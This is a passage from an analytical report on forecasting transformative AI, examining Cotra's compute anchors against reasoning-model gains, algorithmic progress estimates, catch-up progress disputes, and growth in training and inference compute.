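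Besides the final training run, the developer had to run the research agents and their experiments. Cotra's total leaves out this compute, but a count of all the developer's research compute would include it. A forecaster who looks only at the final run would see a lower requirement and credit it to better algorithms. The date of transformative AI also depends on when somebody can afford the first model useful enough to speed up research, so the AI Futures Project starts by forecasting an automated coder rather than a transformative model.

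The doubling in this example is an assumption, and several things could prevent it. Research agents and experiments need the same chips, so a developer that used its whole stock to run 424,000 copies would have no chips left to test their ideas on. Some experiments also have to run in sequence, and three four-month training runs done one after another take a year regardless of the number of agents.

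Any work that people still have to do also limits the gain. If AI instantly did the steps that used to take half of a research project's time, and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go twice as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do steps that used to take 90% of the time. Adding copies of the AI wouldn't speed up the remaining 10%, which might include finding good research ideas. Models did badly at that in Redwood Research's trials.

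### The base model as a lower limit

Defenders of the anchor can reply that all these systems still depend on a strong base model. Kim and colleagues found that average performance rose with the model's general ability in all five designs, including the single agent. Sol scored far lower than Astra with the same kind of memory settings. If software and extra copies can't make up for a model that is too weak, any given set of algorithms still requires some minimum amount of training compute.

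The brain comparison also allows for outside help. Millions of people produced the Industrial Revolution, using notebooks, machines and companies. Cotra's virtual human would likewise have a remote worker's tools, and many copies of it would work at once. Giving a model memory and a computer may therefore only match what she had assumed, without lowering the requirement she estimated.

The reply still doesn't make Cotra's estimate a lower limit. She estimated how much training compute would be sufficient, so the minimum for a base model could be far lower, and we can't tell from the brain how far. Existing systems are some evidence that the minimum is above about 5e26 FLOP, the largest published estimate of a model's training compute. Systems built on models of that size haven't made the world economy grow ten times as fast, though slow adoption may be part of the reason. Cotra's medium-horizon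 requirement falls to about 4e31 FLOP after six years of threefold algorithmic progress, which leaves a gap of nearly 5 OOM in which the minimum could lie.

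## Whether reasoning gains are algorithmic progress or a break in the trend

Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms reduce the training compute needed for a given capability at a steady rate. If reasoning models are another such improvement, a forecaster can account for them by raising that rate. Otherwise, no rate will be right, because the gain depends on something the model leaves out. To tell which is the case, we need a definition of algorithmic progress that reasoning models could either meet or fail to meet.

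### What ordinary progress would look like

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calculates compute-equivalent gain as C′/C, where C is the improved model's training compute and C′ is the training compute a model without the improvement would need to perform as well.

This gives one number, measured at one amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces that number with a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) compute to match what the old method achieves with C. An improvement is an ordinary discount if f has the same value at every scale and on every task.

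Forecasts can change greatly depending on whether the compute multiplier from reasoning is constant or grows with compute. A constant multiplier of 10 lowers Cotra's medium-horizon requirement from 3e34 FLOP to 3e33. If the multiplier is 10 at 1e24 FLOP but grows tenfold with every hundredfold increase in compute, the requirement falls to about 2e28. The multiplier at 1e24 FLOP is 10 in both cases, so measuring it there can't show which is correct.

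To count as ordinary progress, gains must also arrive at a steady rate, since Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress halves the training compute required at fixed intervals. They must not require extra compute at inference either. Reasoning would break the trend if its multiplier varied with scale or task, if the rate of progress changed, or if the forecaster had to count inference compute as a second input.

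The usual estimate of threefold progress a year can't settle these questions, because it assumes some of the answers. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published in 2024 by Anson Ho and colleagues. They model a network with N parameters as though it had an effective size of

N_eff = N × exp(α(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year and α is the growth rate. They treat training data in the same way. Efficiency in this model depends only on the date, so fitting it to data can't show whether large models gained more than small ones.

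Agreement with other estimates is weaker support than it looks, because the estimates are of different quantities and may agree partly by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three halving times: 8 months for the training compute needed to reach a set performance, 6 months from a guess by Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from the falling price of running open models.

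### Gains that differ by task

Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques that developers apply after pretraining. Most had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, meaning that they improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and many had a gain above 20. The techniques were cheap to add, since fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but some made each answer far more expensive.

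| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | Unchanged |
| Showing the model a few solved examples | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for a chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on one maths benchmark | 200 times |
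| Fine-tuning on human preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | Unchanged |

Most of these figures are lower bounds taken from other researchers' results. The tool-using model, for example, had 6.7 billion parameters and outperformed GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so its gain was at least 20. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure, but the variation between tasks is too large to be measurement error. Because of this variation, post-training methods could not be treated as a single discount on training compute even a year before o1.

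Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Ho and Berg, applied the same measure to o1 and its successors. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute. It then used the curve to estimate the compute needed to reach o1's score, and divided this by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond the gain was about 9-fold, although reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the actual compute.

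Across GPQA Diamond, MATH and a mock AIME exam, one analysis's central estimate of the gain from reasoning was about tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, a tenfold gain equals about two years of progress. But for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its longest reasoning, the gain on the mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks in the analysis showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning barely helped with creative writing or with guessing where someone took a photograph.

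Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which makes training easier. That can't be the whole explanation, since reasoning models also outperformed GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers. Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear right answers, so more than 10% of real work probably gains nothing from reasoning.

The tenfold figure may also understate the gain from reasoning. The newer GPT models on the fitted curve had better algorithms as well as more compute, so the curve exaggerates what compute alone achieves. The figure also depends on which score researchers choose to match. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that old methods can reach an easy score with a little more compute, which makes better algorithms seem to contribute little. If the score is hard, old methods may need an arbitrarily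 large amount of compute, and algorithms seem to explain nearly everything.

Reasoning gains vary between tasks, which is a serious problem for Cotra's question because a transformative model needs many abilities at once. If reasoning cuts the compute needed for mathematics a hundredfold but doesn't reduce the compute needed for an equally necessary skill, the compute needed for the whole model may hardly fall. A forecaster who applies the average gain to the total assumes that the skills with small gains either aren't needed or already require less compute.

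### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether ordinary algorithmic progress is a stable multiplier. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that language models became 22,000 times as compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach's team trained small models with and without various innovations from the period.

Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute on their own. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the kind of language model that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so multiplying published gains together overstates the total.

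The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with compute. It was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better level that took more compute to reach. Extrapolating both trends to 2023 levels of compute gives a 352-fold advantage for an early transformer. A 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between parameters and data provides another 3.7-fold gain. Both changes help larger models more, and together they account for 88% of the total improvement on a log scale.

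The rate of progress depends on the starting point. A series of modern transformers trained with ever more compute becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but makes no progress relative to an ordinary transformer because it is always twice as efficient. Since compute grew about 4.1-fold a year, the 63% means that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.2-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, without anybody inventing anything new.

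However, the experiments were very small. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the team trained LSTMs with less than 1e17 FLOP and extrapolated the results to 1e23. Its author, Ho, also thinks scale can't explain why AI kept improving over the previous year, when training compute grew little. He suspects that better data contributed more, including synthetic data from larger models. His best guess is that training efficiency, including post-training, improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

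Gundlach and colleagues' analysis ends in 2023 and excludes reasoning. Some evidence suggests that the multiplier from reasoning also depends on scale. Davidson and colleagues noted that asking for a chain of thought usually helps larger models more, and Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. In the MIRI comparison of OpenAI's two open models, the larger one gained more from extra reasoning on most of the harder benchmarks but less on some easier ones. None of this evidence gives a value of f(C) for reasoning at the scale of a transformative model.

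Even if the multiplier for reasoning grows with scale, that wouldn't distinguish reasoning from earlier progress, because the multiplier for the transformer, the most important innovation of its period, also grows with scale. That finding is a bigger problem for Cotra's way of modelling algorithms in general, since a discount that comes partly from using more compute would shrink if compute stopped growing.

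### Faster progress since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. An increase of that size would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

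Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether a straight line could explain the data just as well. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and compared how well they predicted the next six months. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions for the index, METR's time horizons and a combined measure of mathematics. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

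A fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not been training models for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on maths and programming, where the gains from reasoning were already known to be large.

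Progress on these measures therefore sped up. This weakens one of Alexander's arguments in Astral Codex Ten, that the 2024 kink concerned something Cotra wasn't measuring. Ho treats the index as roughly linear in the logarithm of effective compute, so faster growth in the index should mean faster growth in effective compute, the quantity Cotra was forecasting.

But a forecaster can explain the steeper slope in several ways, including faster algorithmic progress. If effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year before the change, a gain of 8 points a year works out to 7.8 points per order of magnitude. At that rate, gaining 15 points a year requires effective compute to grow about 85-fold a year. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold, algorithms must improve about 24-fold a year instead of threefold. That is a large change, but it is within Ho's range, so a defender of the framework can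 enter the new rate.

A one-time jump would also explain much of the data. By the end of 2025, the faster rate had added about 12 points beyond the old trend. A single tenfold gain, which is what Ho and Berg estimated for reasoning, would account for nearly 8 of them. The difference on the index is similar for one of the model pairs they compared: Claude Sonnet 3.7 with long reasoning scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor. The difference between o1 and GPT-4o was 12.5 points, equivalent to a 40-fold gain, though the scores are uncertain by several points. If the jump is the main cause, the old slope should return once developers have exhausted the gains from reasoning.

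Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the acceleration is temporary, with companies rapidly scaling up expensive methods from a very low base. Kokotajlo explained METR's data in much the same way and expected growth to slow again. Until growth slowed, the slope would look the same as if the change were permanent.

The timing fits reasoning models only loosely. The break Epoch AI found in the index came five months before OpenAI announced o1. The best score rose 27 points from April 2024 to November 2025, and 4 of those points came in May 2024 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wasn't a reasoning model. Its score has an interval almost 9 points wide, so the date of the break is also uncertain. Because developers were increasing inference compute, reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens in the same few months, as Epoch AI cautions, dividing the models into two groups can't separate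 the effects.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that the two accelerations confirm each other. It compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Developers and benchmark designers also respond to each other, so both measures may have sped up because people changed what they tested. This is a good reason not to count them as independent evidence, but it doesn't explain why the maths scores rose so much.

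Later data will be even harder to interpret if AI speeds up its own development. Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment dated November 2026, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. A steeper slope could then come from faster research, even if each technique improves a model by the same amount as before. To tell these explanations apart, forecasters need to know how much compute went into each stage of training and into each answer, which the slope doesn't show.

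### The dispute over catch-up progress

The argument over inference as a second input intensified in December 2025 because of a much higher estimate of algorithmic progress. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing ability falls. He calls this catch-up progress. It differs from frontier progress because developers who are catching up can copy known methods and train on stronger models' outputs.

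Scher used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of 13 score levels, he listed every model that reached it with less training compute than any before, then fitted a line to the falling compute requirement. The median decline was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward levels with better data gave 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. After considering other research, he settled on about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

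A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, objected that Scher's detailed results ranged from a 1.15-fold to a 19,000-fold fall each year, and went far higher with Grok 4 included. The commenter suspected that two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, caused the high results. When Scher removed both, the median was still 16, while the weighted average fell to 44. The commenter withdrew that claim but still thought the estimate was too high, partly because later models were more likely to have had reasoning training.

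Scher asked why that was a flaw. An analyst of an earlier period could similarly have complained that later models were more likely to be transformers, and he would have answered that adopting transformers was algorithmic progress. The commenter replied that people measure catch-up to find out what a given benefit costs. Training compute used to be a good proxy for that cost, but it no longer is for reasoning models, because a developer can spend less on training in exchange for making every answer more expensive.

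The reply identifies a real difference. A method that gets the same performance from a tenth of the training compute usually produces a smaller network, which also takes less compute to run. The transformer's gains therefore didn't require extra compute with each use. Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort, so his training figures leave out some of the compute behind their performance. Another commenter noted that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored about 50 on the index with reasoning and 41 without, after the same training. Whether it counts as efficient for its training compute depends on how long the user lets it think.

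Scher checked his results by comparing Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later and took about a tenth of the training compute. With reasoning, the newer model performed better but cost more to use, because it wrote many more tokens at about the same price per token. On this evidence alone, the commenter would seem to be right.

However, Scher also compared the two base models, before either had been trained to follow instructions or reason, and found that they performed very similarly. Training compute fell tenfold over that period, or about 40-fold a year, and the fall seems to have come from better pretraining. Some of it may have come from training on the outputs of stronger models, which Scher deliberately counts as catch-up progress. One pair of models can't establish a general rate, but it shows that fast catch-up doesn't always come from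 longer reasoning.

The two sides also disagreed about when inference costs matter. Scher's main concern was catastrophic misuse, and he cited a study in which AI developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Doubling that price would hardly matter to an attacker. The commenter accepted this for tasks that are already cheap, but argued that running costs matter at the frontier of economically useful work. The commenter's case is the relevant one for forecasting transformative AI, because the system has to do an enormous amount of work at a price people will pay.

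Prices for a given benchmark score reflect inference, and in the study by Gundlach and colleagues they fell only 5- to 10-fold a year. Scher took price trends as a small reason to favour a lower rate of catch-up, though he noted that prices and training compute aren't directly comparable. But later models can match some of the gains from reasoning without long chains of thought. Kimi K2 Instruct, which answers without extended reasoning, came within two points of o1 on Epoch AI's index only seven months after o1's full release. When later models can do without long reasoning this soon, treating reasoning as ordinary algorithmic progress gives only a small error after a year or so, but the error is large for a new ability that still takes millions of tokens per task.

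Scher and the commenter made nearly the same forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached a score of 65 in September 2025 with about 3.8e24 FLOP of training compute. Scher predicted that the least training compute used to reach that score a year later would be 1.9e23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and the commenter predicted 3e23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction. But the commenter didn't think the whole reduction should count as algorithmic progress.

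## How much each way of counting moves the forecast

Scher's forecast and the commenter's differed by a factor of about 1.6, or 0.2 OOM. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, that difference equals a little over two months of progress. The other disputed corrections can be measured on the same scale. The inputs below come from published sources, but the calculations that combine them are original to this report.

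### The gap that remains

Epoch AI centres Cotra's short-horizon requirement on about 1e32 FLOP and her medium-horizon requirement on 3e34, both with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. With 2020 algorithms, a developer would need 200,000 times as much compute as that for the short horizon and 60 million times as much for the medium one. Cotra's own text gives 1e31 for the short horizon, which would reduce the first multiple to 20,000.

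Six years of algorithmic progress reduce the requirement by a factor of 4.8 at about 1.3-fold a year, the rate Alexander gives for Cotra's forecast, and by a factor of 729 at threefold a year. The table subtracts this progress, then adds RL compute equal to pretraining, then lets the developer replace some training compute with inference. Each figure is the remaining gap in OOM.

| Corrections applied | Short horizon, 1.3-fold | Short horizon, threefold | Medium horizon, 1.3-fold | Medium horizon, threefold |
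|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Six years of algorithmic progress | 4.6 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Progress and RL | 4.3 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| Progress, RL and 1 OOM exchanged | 3.3 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Progress, RL and 2 OOM exchanged | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Progress, RL and 3 OOM exchanged | 1.3 | −0.9 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

A negative gap means that the largest known run already exceeds the requirement. That happens only with the short horizon, fast algorithmic progress and an exchange of 3 OOM. An exchange that large would require most of the relevant work to have answers that are easy to check.

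The RL correction may count compute that the Grok 4 estimate already includes. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, based on Grok 3's training resources and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up training since then. It warns that xAI's statements are often vague. Dividing 5e26 FLOP by those hours gives about 5.6e14 FLOP per second per chip, more than half of the H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu assumed only 15% to 35% of peak for pretraining. Unless xAI did much of the work at lower precision, the true total could easily be half as large, which would cancel the 0.3 OOM that RL adds.

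Developers have probably trained larger models since. Epoch AI can estimate undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, but it doesn't do this for reasoning models because their scores also depend on inference. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an unofficial estimate of about 1e27 FLOP for Claude Mythos, or 1.3e27 if 200,000 H100s ran for three months at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. Either figure would narrow every gap in the table by 0.3 to 0.4 OOM.

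### From OOM to years

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, growing by one order of magnitude takes 1/log₁₀(g) years. Alexander gives a figure of 3.6-fold annual growth for Cotra's forecast, which works out to 1.8 years. He reports 10.7-fold growth from Epoch AI's data, which shortens the time to just under one year.

| Change in the accounts | OOM | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
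|---|---|---|---|
| Add RL equal to pretraining | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Exchange 1 OOM of training for inference | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Exchange 2 OOM | 2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Exchange 3 OOM | 3 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Raise algorithmic progress since 2020 from 1.3-fold to threefold | 2.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Move from the medium to the short horizon | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Drop the horizon multiplier from the medium requirement | 4.5 | 8.1 | 4.4 |

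Faster algorithmic progress has a larger effect than its row shows, because it also shortens the time needed for each remaining OOM. The medium gap is 7.1 OOM at the slow rates and takes almost 13 years to close, while at the fast rates it is 4.9 OOM and takes less than five years. But the inference correction matters less when growth is fast. Exchanging 1 OOM of training for inference brings the date forward by nearly two years at the slow rates and by one year at the fast rates.

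### Dropping the horizon multiplier

Cotra's medium band runs from 1,000 to 1 million subjective seconds, with a log-scale midpoint of about 32,000 seconds, or nine hours. Dividing 3e34 FLOP by 32,000 gives about 1e30 FLOP, the compute needed to train the same brain-sized network if each data point took one subjective second. The same calculation for the short-horizon figure, with a midpoint of 32 seconds, gives 3e30. Putting Cotra's central values directly into her formula gives 6e30. Six years of threefold annual progress reduce these requirements to between 1.3e27 and 9e27 FLOP, only 0.4 to 1.3 orders of magnitude above Grok 4's training compute.

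The horizon multiplier accounts for 4.5 of the twelve OOM Cotra was trying to cover, about twice the effect of correcting six years of algorithmic progress, though Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the choice of horizon hardly matters across that range. He also considers the "seconds" anchor ruled out because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, but this confuses the length of a task with the amount of experience needed to learn from it. The short-horizon requirement is still about 1.4e29 FLOP after six years of threefold progress, about 270 times Grok 4's compute, so the absence of transformative AI doesn't yet count against that anchor.

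If the model still has to practise long tasks, dropping the multiplier altogether leaves out the compute for that practice, which a forecaster can add separately. Suppose the brain-sized model needs 5.3 million rollouts, as many as R1-Zero, and each lasts 16 subjective hours. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, generating them takes 3e27 FLOP and training on them takes 9e27. The total of 1.2e28 FLOP adds about 1% to the requirement of 1e30.

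If skills transferred so poorly that the model needed 1,000 such runs, the requirement would rise to about 1.3e31 FLOP. That is 13 times the requirement without the long tasks, but still less than 1/2,000 of Cotra's medium-horizon figure.

### Counting reasoning twice

The threefold rate of algorithmic progress comes from models released up to 2023, and Scher notes in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* that it covers only pretraining. A forecaster who uses it can reasonably subtract a separate gain for reasoning. But Scher's rate of 16- to 60-fold a year and Ho's best guess of tenfold both include post-training, so they already include some of that gain.

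A forecaster who assumes threefold progress a year for four years and tenfold a year for the next two gets a total of 8,100-fold, or 3.9 OOM, about 1 OOM more than six years at threefold. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques allow a developer to match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of its pretraining compute. In its example, a developer spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training can cut the pretraining bill to $20 million. This tenfold saving is about the same size as the 1 OOM difference between the two forecasts.

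If the forecaster then subtracts another OOM because longer reasoning can replace training, they count the same saving twice. This makes the forecast about a year too early if growth is 10.7-fold a year, or nearly two years too early if it is 3.6-fold. Subtracting more is justified only if the developer uses more inference compute than the models from which the rate was measured.

Forecasters can make a similar mistake with the growth rate for future years. Replacing an order of magnitude of training compute with longer reasoning is a one-time saving, so it should bring the forecast date forward without making effective compute grow faster after that.

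### Growth in training compute

The November update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the 3.6-fold in Alexander's figures. With threefold algorithmic progress a year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, or one order of magnitude every ten months. The rerun of Davidson's model in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* used a slightly lower rate of 12-fold.

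Developers achieved some of this growth by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year, but that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, growth would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster. At the 3.6-fold rate, effective compute would grow about 10.7-fold a year, so the faster conversion above still looks reasonable.

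The fivefold trend describes the models trained with the most compute, which aren't always the best. Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most 1.6-fold a year. At that pace, one OOM would take a year and a half even with threefold algorithmic progress a year.

Chip supply is also growing more slowly than the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI says the evidence for this isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

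Some developers' compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, or fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the total that year. If their combined use kept growing fourfold a year while the stock tripled, they would use all of it in about five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the supply. With 2.5-fold growth in compute and threefold algorithmic progress a year, one OOM would take about 1.1 years.

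Money could run out at about the same time. Epoch AI reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million, so at that rate a run five years later would cost about $260 billion. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* likewise expects physical compute to keep growing at its current pace only until around 2030, unless AGI looks very close by then.

If compute grew fivefold and algorithms improved threefold a year, the medium gap would close in about four years, with a training run costing roughly $90 billion. Replacing one order of magnitude of training compute with inference compute would reduce the cost to about $30 billion. If algorithms improved only 1.3-fold a year, closing the gap would take almost nine years and a run costing $27 trillion, so spending growth would have to slow long before then.

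### Growth in inference capacity

The exchange also depends on having enough chips for inference. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough measures of demand for tokens were growing about tenfold. In November, it reported that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Long agentic tasks depend heavily on how fast chips can read from memory, and this speed has been improving faster than the speed of their arithmetic.

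At the usual exchange rates, saving 1 OOM of training takes 1 to 2 OOM more inference per task. For a fixed number of tasks, inference capacity would take 1.9 to 3.8 years to grow by that much at 3.4-fold a year, or 1.5 to 3 years at 4.6-fold. The saving in training brings the forecast forward by only about one year at 10.7-fold annual growth. If inference capacity is already scarce, the exchange may bring forward the first demonstration of an ability but not its use on a transformative scale.

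The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. At a peak of around 1e15 FLOP per second per H100, it could run 150,000 copies of a model that uses Cotra's 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. Ten times as much inference per task would reduce this to 15,000 copies, and a hundred times as much to 1,500. Actual numbers would be lower because chips don't run at their peak speed, though better algorithms could raise them.

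### Crossing a compute line

Without the horizon multiplier, the lowest estimate of the requirement was 1.3e27 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives the same number as an unofficial figure for the training compute of a 2026 model, which it identifies as probably Mythos 5. Anthropic may therefore have met the requirement already, yet the economy hasn't changed on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This is only weak evidence against dropping the multiplier, because the requirement is a central estimate. Even a forecaster who accepts it should give a model trained with that much compute about an even chance of falling short.

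A compute total also doesn't show how well the developer used the compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI puts Opus 4 at 1.5e26 FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's total, though it calls this estimate speculative. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. A compute requirement lowered to reflect six years of algorithmic progress applies only to a developer who has made or copied that progress.

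A data shortage could cause a similar problem. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a run of 2e28 FLOP in 2028. Eight years of threefold progress a year would reduce Cotra's short-horizon requirement to 1.5e28 FLOP, which the run would exceed. But the 2028 model would need 4.5 times as much data as the projection gives it, and it is unclear how much this shortage would reduce the gain in effective compute.

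A transformative system could also arrive before anyone reaches the forecast's compute threshold. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that compute and time horizons had both grown by a factor of three to four a year. Horizons then grew faster in 2024 and 2025, gaining about two years of ordinary progress without faster growth in compute costs. If another change of method has a similar effect, developers could reach a given ability with less compute than the past rate of algorithmic progress implies.
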